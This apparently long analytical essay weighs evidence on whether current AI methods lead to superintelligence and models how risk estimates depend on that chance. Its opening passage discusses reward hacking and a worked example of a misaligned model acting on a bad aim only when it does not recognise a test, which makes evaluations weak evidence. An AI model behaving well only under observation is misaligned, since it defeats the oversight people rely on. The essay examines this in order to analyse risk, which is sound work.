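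The evidence is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models, cheated least in Gray Swan's test, so cheating doesn't always increase with ability. But Anthropic says reward hacking becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance. It also admits that its pre-release checks did not detect the severe misalignment it found when investigating recent security incidents.

None of the experiments shows a current model steadily pursuing one unwanted goal in everything it does. MIRI's argument depends on that kind of persistence, which MIRI expects to come from training on longer and harder tasks. Many of the observed failures look more like a tendency to act out a bad character in certain situations. That tendency could still be very dangerous in a very powerful system, but it might be easier to notice, because the system would not be consistent enough to hide it.

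A consistent system would be harder to test, especially if it could tell when it was being tested. Suppose that a model with a bad aim acts on it in 10% of tempting situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it never recognises one, 100 tests are almost certain to catch it. If it recognises 99% of them, the chance of catching it is only

$$1-(1-0.1\times 0.01)^{100}\approx 9.5\%$$

Good behaviour in those 100 tests would then be very weak evidence of good aims, unless researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether it had recognised that it was being tested.

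## Evidence on whether current methods lead to superintelligence

A system that pursues aims nobody chose is far more dangerous if it is more capable than everyone who might stop it. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a useful test of whether a way of building AI could lead to such a system. He asked whether people would build the first human-level AI by an "extendible method", one they could easily improve to get a more intelligent system.

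Some methods of producing human-level intelligence can't be improved to produce greater intelligence. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain in software might have the same limit, because a more accurate copy wouldn't be more intelligent. Chalmers thought machine learning could probably be improved in this way, in which case AI somewhat above the human level should soon follow AI at the human level.

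To get from there to superintelligence, Chalmers also had to assume that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Without that assumption, people could improve a method for a few rounds and then get stuck. They might have AI better than any human, but not superintelligence, which by Chalmers's standard is as far above the best human as the best human is above a mouse.

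### Do improvements get harder faster than AI gets better?

David Thorstad, another philosopher, disputes this premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Chalmers had argued that the fairly small gap in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that even if one gain in intelligence has such a large effect, further gains may not. He expects good ideas to become harder to find and research to stall at its slowest step. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

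A little arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Measure AI by its effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. Suppose the next doubling takes a time $T$, each later doubling needs $k$ times as much research as the one before, and each doubling makes research $m$ times as fast. Then $n$ doublings take

$$T\left[1+\frac{k}{m}+\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^2+\dots+\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^{n-1}\right]$$

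If $m$ is larger than $k$, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the total time never exceeds $T/(1-k/m)$. If $T$ is six months, $k=1.5$ and $m=2$, the limit is two years, although physical obstacles would stop the process at some point. If $k=2$ and $m=1.5$, each doubling takes a third longer than the one before, so there is no explosion.

One of Thorstad's examples bears on $k$. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That increase was spread over about 20 doublings, and $18^{1/20}$ is about 1.16, so each doubling needed only about 16% more research than the one before. AI that sped up research by more than 16% with each doubling would more than offset this increase.

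His point about chess concerns $m$, and it is the stronger objection. If twice the computing power buys only slightly better research, even a slow rise in difficulty could stop an explosion. Nobody can work out $m$ from first principles, but AI companies now use their own models heavily enough for outsiders to look for its effects.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave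 it free use of its models.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the index's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Measurement | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
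| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later gains look too large. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. All these figures depend on a point on the index meaning the same at the top of the scale as lower down, which is hard to check.

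METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

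Outsiders can't check the 80% figure and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible because a list of techniques that work would be valuable to a competitor.

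Anthropic's public statement could have been more informative. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The statement was defensible because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but few readers would have guessed how close to 2 the company was.

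#### Could something else explain it?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a simpler explanation, that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's models had no such speed-up then, but had a similar one in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused the later speed-up on top of the earlier one, the best models should now be improving at about four times the original rate, and they aren't.

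Others have argued about the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. Several accounts of progress fit the data because there are few data points.

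OpenAI's models pose a similar puzzle because they suddenly got better at predicting text. METR published an analysis of the improvement on November 24. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the cause is ordinary: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once.

These explanations weaken the evidence that AI is already improving AI, but they give much less reason to think that current methods are running out. If nostalgebraist is right, adding reinforcement learning at scale doubled the pace of progress at two companies. If gw is right, even the oldest part of the method could still yield large gains. In both cases people are extending the method, as Chalmers's test requires, but neither explanation shows whether AI could take over that work.

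### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers about ten times faster. Her calculation has three stages, each with its own assumptions.

She starts from the fact that models improve through better software as well as more hardware, and assumes that hardware is growing no faster than before. The whole acceleration must then come from software. If the overall pace is $F$ times what it was, and software used to provide a share $s$ of the growth in effective computing power, software progress must now be faster by a factor of

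$$q=1+\frac{F-1}{s}$$

With $F=2$ and $s$ between a half and two thirds, $q$ is between 2.5 and 3, which matches her figures. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Her next assumption is about how researchers make software better. They need time to think and computing power to run experiments, and she treats the two as equally important:

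$$\text{pace of software progress}\propto\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{experiments}}$$

If computing power for experiments grows only as before, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Finally, she assumes that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic has been using them up faster for months, while its human staff has grown at roughly the same rate as before, so AI must now contribute more than it did at the start. This raises her estimate from between four and nine to about ten, a number she calls very uncertain.

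A tenfold speed-up in this sense is a bigger gain than a tenfold increase in staff. It is as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. Ten people can't do ten times as much useful work in an hour as one person, because they have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires labour to speed up fourfold if labour matters twice as much as experiments, and nearly 16-fold if experiments matter twice as much as labour. With the all-developer figure of 1.4 in place of 2, and $s$ set to one half, the first two stages give only about 3.

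#### Checking the tenfold figure

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's result. But people are often poor judges of their own productivity and can easily forget the time they spend checking and repairing an AI system's work.

The amount of code engineers produce is another clue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree.

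OpenAI's staff seem to value AI much less than the tenfold figure implies. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a survey of 101 of them found that the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If output is proportional to staff, a team cut to 60% of its size produces as much as before when agents multiply each person's output by $1/0.6$, or about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, and respondents may have assumed they would otherwise use older agents, so 1.7 may be too low. But someone who really did ten days' work in a day with AI should be willing to give up more than 40% of the team.

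A factor of two or three therefore seems at least as well supported as a factor of ten. Even the smaller factor would be a very large effect for a technology that could barely write a working program five years earlier.

Cotra writes in her subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This requires $m$ to stay above $k$ for many doublings in a row. In her own model, making researchers another ten times faster would make software progress only about 3.2 times faster, because the supply of experiments would not change. If some experiments are indispensable, the gain would be smaller still, as Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks implies. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted details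 of the analysis of bottlenecks, and those details would help most in deciding between Cotra and Thorstad.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's other well-known measure, the time horizon, is easier to interpret than an index. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks and run AI systems on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the people need rather than how long the AI takes.

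If $p(t)$ is a system's chance of completing a task that takes a person a time $t$, METR's original method fits the curve

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

where $\alpha$ is higher for a more capable system and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is zero when the chance is a half, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. GPT-4's is about four minutes.

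In November 2026, METR released an updated version with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year would take about 5.6 doublings, or 20 months.

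Forecasters have tended to expect slower progress than has occurred. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March METR had already estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

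#### What the statisticians found

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. It is therefore much easier for developers to extend the length of tasks an AI can do from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

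This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive than it looked, but not the recent progress, because the relationship is close to what METR assumed for tasks longer than 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also don't challenge the exponential growth itself. The human times for very long tasks are a separate problem. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks, so it used an expert's estimate, and Cotra says such guesses are more common among long tasks.

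ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human completion times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is fairly secure for tasks of this kind. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of one working week could really be two days or more than two weeks.

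#### Success on real work

Tasks with automatic scoring may not resemble the work people give AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He finds that extrapolations from benchmarks overestimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight, as The Rundown AI reports. If we fit METR's curve to these four numbers, using the middle of each range, we get:

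| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Length completed half the time | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Length completed 80% of the time | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% figures come from extrapolating well below the tasks OpenAI reported on, so they are only rough estimates, but they are consistent with Naam's claim that reliability has improved slowly. The 50% horizon grew much faster, doubling about every five months, but is far shorter than a week.

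Part of the gap may arise because researchers sometimes delegate work that is badly described or impossible. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, even a superintelligence could complete at most 75%. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed during the year, and people may have got better at choosing what to delegate. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of a week doesn't mean AI can replace an employee for a week. His evidence is weaker on whether AI will eventually be able to, since success on longer tasks is rising inside OpenAI too.

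### New mathematics and unfamiliar games

Some people argue that LLMs can only approach the level of the people they imitate. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a proof of an open problem can't be in the training data.

Mathematical results from the autumn of 2026 count against the objection. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical algorithm can give even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Quantifying the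 mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder, found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than in the previous 33 years.

The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Such mistakes are a reason to check AI's mathematics by computer, as OpenAI did for many of the proofs, but the successful proofs are still new.

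A proof checker can score an attempted proof even when no human knows the answer, so human examples need not limit how good a system becomes at mathematics. Training on human text alone may not be very extendible, in Chalmers's terms, but adding reinforcement learning has taken it beyond the best human work in at least part of mathematics.

ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a player can learn simple games by exploring, without being told the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

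The test's designers chose games that people find easy, so a perfect score only matches human performance. But scores rose quickly, which is a reason not to treat a present weakness as a permanent limit of the method. It is less clear how much of the improvement would carry over to other unfamiliar situations, because developers can train on similar games once a test is public.

### Judgement where feedback is slow

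Superintelligence requires skill at proofs and games, but also judgment about which problems are worth working on and whether a promising result means anything. Reinforcement learning has much less feedback to learn from when training this judgment. A program that checks an answer in one minute can check about half a million in a year, while a team that spends a year on a research direction gets one result, and even then may not know whether another direction would have been better.

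METR included tasks of this sort in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who expects AI to be a normal technology, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

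Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have had little or no skill. In November Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

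The model that reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 did no better than chance at recognising good research proposals. This is evidence against the idea that a single general ability rises with every generation of models. It isn't conclusive, because experts often disagree about proposals and nobody has carried them all out to see which were better, so the model could occasionally be right when it disagrees with the experts.

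AI systems also show weak judgement in everyday work. A METR study listed in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass automated tests. OpenAI's researchers complain about their agents' judgement too. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but people still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

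#### Could trial and error replace judgement?

A researcher with poor judgement can still make discoveries by trying many things. Chen and colleagues set agents to work on misbehaving models, and the agents beat experienced people partly because their result was the best of about 150 attempts. This approach suits AI research fairly well, since a small experiment often takes less than an hour and gives a numerical result.

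It is less suitable for the largest training runs, which are too expensive to repeat 150 times. A company has to guess from small experiments what will work at full size, and that takes the kind of judgement AI seems to lack. If people keep making these guesses, their speed will limit the whole process, however fast the rest becomes.

But people's share of AI research may be shrinking. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce important ideas about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, which is some way short of running a laboratory. Claude also supplied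 some of the ratings behind the estimate.

The evidence that AI progress has accelerated also comes mostly from work that is easy to check. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index that Anthropic adapted, found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to other tasks. METR's estimate of 1.9 covers only well-specified tasks. These figures are therefore much stronger evidence that AI will surpass people at programming and mathematics than that it will surpass them at everything.

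### What researchers expected

Sceptics often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey now mainly shows what researchers thought before AI scored a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, let alone proved the Riemann hypothesis. Its question also used "current methods" in the narrow sense, so a respondent could have expected neural networks to reach human level with a few new ideas and still have answered "unlikely".

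The 2026 interviews at OpenAI are more recent, but they cover one company and the interviewers didn't ask the same question. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. OpenAI's researchers see unreleased models, which most academics don't, but they also have money and reputation invested in the methods. Neither group has a record of predicting superintelligence, so the measurements deserve more weight than the opinions.

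### Results that would settle the matter

The strongest evidence for continued self-improvement would be a controlled experiment. A company could give its newest model to a random half of its research teams, leave the rest with last year's model, and compare how much each half improved the next model per unit of computing power. It could then repeat the experiment with each generation. If the advantage from the newer model kept growing even as the remaining problems got harder, $m$ would be larger than $k$, and Thorstad's main objection would fail for as long as that lasted.

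A similar test could measure judgement. AI would choose some research directions and experienced people would choose others, with equal budgets and the choosers' identities hidden. If the AI's choices turned out better a year or two later, especially in fields such as biology where no program can check the answer, that would be strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning only works where feedback is quick. A system that also exceeded the best people in most other fields would settle whether current methods lead to superintelligence, but too late for anyone to prepare.

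Evidence that current methods do not lead to superintelligence would take longer to collect. Suppose developers increased computing power tenfold over several years, but models still chose research proposals no better than chance, and progress fell back to its 2024 rate once the gains from reinforcement learning were used up. This would be strong evidence that scaling up present training methods is not enough. It could not rule out current methods in the broad sense of training large neural networks, because someone might still find another way to train them.

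The outcome would be hardest to interpret if AI surpassed everyone at mathematics and programming but its judgement stayed poor. Such a system would not be a superintelligence by MIRI's definition, which covers all capacities. But people could supply the judgement and use the system to search for a better method of building AI, much as they are beginning to do now.

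## How an estimate of the danger changes with the chance of superintelligence

The evidence does not settle how likely current methods are to produce a superintelligence. How much this uncertainty matters depends on one's other beliefs about the danger, and can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

MIRI's warning is about what would happen if someone built superintelligence. Anyone who becomes convinced that LLMs are a dead end has reason to think this is less likely, but has learned nothing about what would follow if it happened. Similarly, finding that a volcano is less likely to erupt than people feared changes how much the town below should spend on evacuation routes this year, but not how much damage an eruption would do.

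### Concern without inevitability

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) suggests in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that work on AI safety can be worthwhile even when the danger is uncertain. He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety although he is very unsure how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

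That figure is a thousandth of the world's population, and it is the same whether the danger falls from 90% to 89.9% or from 5% to 4.9%. But the institute can't reduce the danger by 0.1 percentage points unless the danger is at least that large. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, removing it completely would save about eight expected lives, and the institute's staff could do more good elsewhere. It is also hard to show that the work would achieve the reduction when sensible people's estimates of the danger differ by tens of percentage points. So Gowers's calculation gives good reason to take a moderate probability seriously, but it is weak support for funding any particular project.

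### A formula with three cases

To see how much depends on superintelligence, choose a period, such as the next 30 years, and divide the future into three cases. Current methods reach superintelligence, or they fail and another method reaches it, or nobody builds one. Let $p$ be the chance that current methods succeed, and $r$ the chance that another method does if they fail. The conditional risks, meaning the probabilities of catastrophe in the three cases, are $a$, $b$ and $c$. The total risk is then

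$$P=pa+(1-p)rb+(1-p)(1-r)c$$

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that superintelligence would bring a 30% risk of catastrophe however people built it, so $a=b=0.3$. Let $r=0.2$, and let the risk without superintelligence be $c=0.03$. Someone who thinks current methods have an even chance of success gets

$$P=0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.2\times0.3+0.5\times0.8\times0.03\approx0.19$$

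If a sceptic persuades this person to cut $p$ to 0.1, $P$ falls to about 0.11. The danger nearly halves, but it falls much less than $p$ does, because two of the three terms get larger when current methods fail.

Now suppose AI would be almost as dangerous without superintelligence, perhaps because it would help people make biological weapons, so that $c=0.25$. The same cut in $p$ then lowers $P$ only from 0.28 to 0.26.

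To get a general rule, write $F$ for the risk if current methods fail:

$$F=rb+(1-r)c\qquad\text{so that}\qquad P=F+p(a-F)$$

Each percentage point of $p$ therefore adds $a-F$ percentage points to the danger, or in full

$$a-[\,rb+(1-r)c\,]$$

In the example with a low $c$, this is 0.216, so cutting $p$ by 40 points lowers $P$ by almost 9 points. With a high $c$, it is only 0.04, and the same cut lowers $P$ by less than 2 points. The more the danger from current methods succeeding exceeds the danger from their failing, the more $P$ depends on their chance of success.

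The answer also depends on which disaster $P$ refers to. AI could plausibly help people kill millions without superintelligence, but killing everyone would be much harder, so $c$ should be smaller for extinction than for catastrophe in general. Doubts about superintelligence are therefore more reassuring about extinction than about lesser disasters. A post on the AI newsletter Interconnects describes extinction as too unlikely to be worth discussing but treats other disasters, such as cyberattacks, as serious concerns.

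How someone defines "current methods" should not affect their total. Somebody who counts LeCun's world models as a current method will give a higher $p$ than somebody who doesn't, but should also give a lower $r$ and adjust $a$ to cover a wider range of systems.

#### Why the chance fell

So far, only $p$ has changed. In practice, whatever persuades someone to lower $p$ will often affect the other numbers too.

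Suppose $c$ was 0.25 because people expected AI to become very good at biology. If they cut $p$ to 0.1 because progress has stalled well short of that, they should lower $c$ as well. With $c$ at 0.1, $P$ falls from 0.28 to about 0.16, rather than to 0.26 as it would with $c$ unchanged. If they instead cut $p$ because AI had superb technical skills but poor judgement, they would have much less reason to lower $c$, since such a system could still help someone make a weapon.

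A failure of current methods could also increase $r$, because investors and researchers would turn to other approaches. In the original example, with $c=0.03$, if $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while $r$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, $P$ falls only from 0.19 to 0.18. So even someone who thinks AI is fairly harmless without superintelligence should ask what laboratories would try next before taking reassurance from the prospect that LLMs will fail.

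### The four views in the formula

The values in this table are again invented. They show how the danger depends on $p$ under each view, and the people who hold these views have not endorsed them.

| View | $r$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $P$ if $p=0.5$ | $P$ if $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would kill everyone | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 58% | 29% |
| Progress will be slow and manageable | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
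| AI can cause catastrophe without superintelligence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 28% | 26% |
| Current methods are safer than the alternatives | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 25% | 38% |

Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate is the most sensitive to $p$ in this table, but only because $r$ is low. Given the table's conditional risks, MIRI's figure of over 90% requires about a 95% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence. Someone that confident has little reason to care which method produces it, because if $r$ were 0.9, cutting $p$ from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower the danger only from 90% to 87%.

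Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI even as it becomes very capable, so all three of their conditional risks should be low. A breakthrough in LLMs would raise $p$ but barely change their estimate of the danger, which fits their refusal to treat one product launch as a test of their view.

LeCun and Newport mainly dispute the value of $p$. As $p$ approaches zero, $P$ approaches $F$, so the estimate depends on what happens after current methods fail. Newport also doubts that any other method will succeed soon, so his estimate depends mainly on $c$, and his prediction of "cyber mayhem" implies that he thinks $c$ is small. LeCun is building an alternative and presumably expects it to work, so his optimism depends on $b$ and on his claim that the systems he has in mind would be safe by design.

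People who worry about AI without superintelligence give $c$ a high value, so they can accept nearly everything sceptics say about LLMs and keep almost the same estimate of the danger.

The last row is closest to Byrnes's view, if $p$ is taken as the chance that LLMs in particular lead to superintelligence. Here $a-F$ is negative, so lowering $p$ raises the estimate of the danger. With these conditional risks, that happens whenever the chance that another method succeeds is above about 15%. Belrose expects other designs to share most of the advantages of LLMs, so for him $a$ and $b$ would both be low, and changing $p$ would hardly affect the estimate.

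### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the same problem from the other direction. Goldstein also co-wrote the paper on language agents. The three philosophers ask how humanity might survive AI, and describe four ways:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- In a cultural plateau, people ban the research that would make it so.
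- With alignment, extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- With oversight, people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese laid on top of one another. Each slice has holes, and disaster gets through only if the holes line up. If $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the chances that the four layers hold, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, then

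$$P(\text{doom})=(1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

In this estimate, "doom" means extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not include cases in which AI governs people but leaves them a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
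| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | about 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | about 66% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Over four layers these differences multiply, so the pessimist's estimate of the chance of doom is 6,561 times as high. Two people can therefore disagree enormously about the total without disagreeing dramatically about any one layer.

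Cappelen and colleagues also show that someone who considers superintelligence unlikely must still be fairly optimistic about controlling it to dismiss the danger. Suppose the two plateaus together give an 80% chance of survival. That leaves a 20% chance that someone builds extremely powerful AI. To keep the chance of doom at or below 5%, alignment or oversight must then have at least a 75% chance of saving us.

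The technical plateau seems to correspond to $1-p$ in the earlier formula, but it is much harder to achieve. Cappelen and colleagues call AI extremely powerful if it could threaten humanity's survival, and they think millions of human-level systems running the economy and weapons might qualify. A technical plateau has to rule out AI this powerful, as well as AI that could let terrorists destroy humanity. Progress could therefore stop short of superintelligence without reaching a plateau in their sense. This danger is part of $c$ in the formula, but they account for it in the definition of the first layer.

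They also consider a period of a few thousand years. They say the arguments that scaling LLMs won't produce planning and that human data will run out may apply more to the next few decades than to millennia. A fifty-year delay would be excellent news for people alive today but would hardly change their estimate.

#### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the four numbers is valid only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. Cappelen and colleagues say so, but this is hard to do in one's head, and people are tempted to judge each layer separately.

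Suppose there is an even chance that competition between companies and countries is too fierce for anyone to stop, test or supervise AI properly, while also driving capabilities past any obstacle. In that world each layer has a 10% chance of holding. In the calmer world each has a 90% chance. Averaged over the two, every layer has a 50% chance, exactly like the moderate optimist's. But the chance that all four fail is

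$$\tfrac12\times0.9^4+\tfrac12\times0.1^4\approx33\%$$

This is more than five times the moderate optimist's 6.25%. The failure of one layer is evidence that we live in the competitive world, so it should lower our confidence in the others. After the first layer fails, the second has only an 18% chance of holding, so a careful moderate optimist would stop giving every layer a 50% chance.

Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge some overlap of this kind between the last two layers. Conflict between AI systems and people over resources would make it harder both to give AI acceptable goals and to supervise it.

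One layer's failure can also strengthen another. In one of their examples, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. The disaster might have led to a ban on further research. Without a ban, research continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that some safety work should aim to use accidents to build support for a ban, as well as to prevent them. But this accident would have destroyed a city, and accidents don't reliably lead to good laws.

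The number of layers is also partly a matter of choice. Cappelen and colleagues allow for adding layers for other ways to survive. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of holding would halve the moderate optimist's estimate to about 3%. Splitting oversight into detecting a dangerous system and disabling it would raise the estimate, since both would have to work. People who put 50% on anything they're unsure about will therefore get different answers depending on how someone else divided up the problem. The model is useful for finding where two people differ, but not for deciding which probabilities they should use.

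### Where public commentators part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for those differences in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has many guests from science and technology. They used several LLMs to break the guests' arguments into five types of premises: present facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other.

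The researchers next identified each pair's root disagreements, meaning those that don't depend on any of the pair's other disagreements. If people disagreed equally often about every type of premise, the two columns below would match. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
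| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

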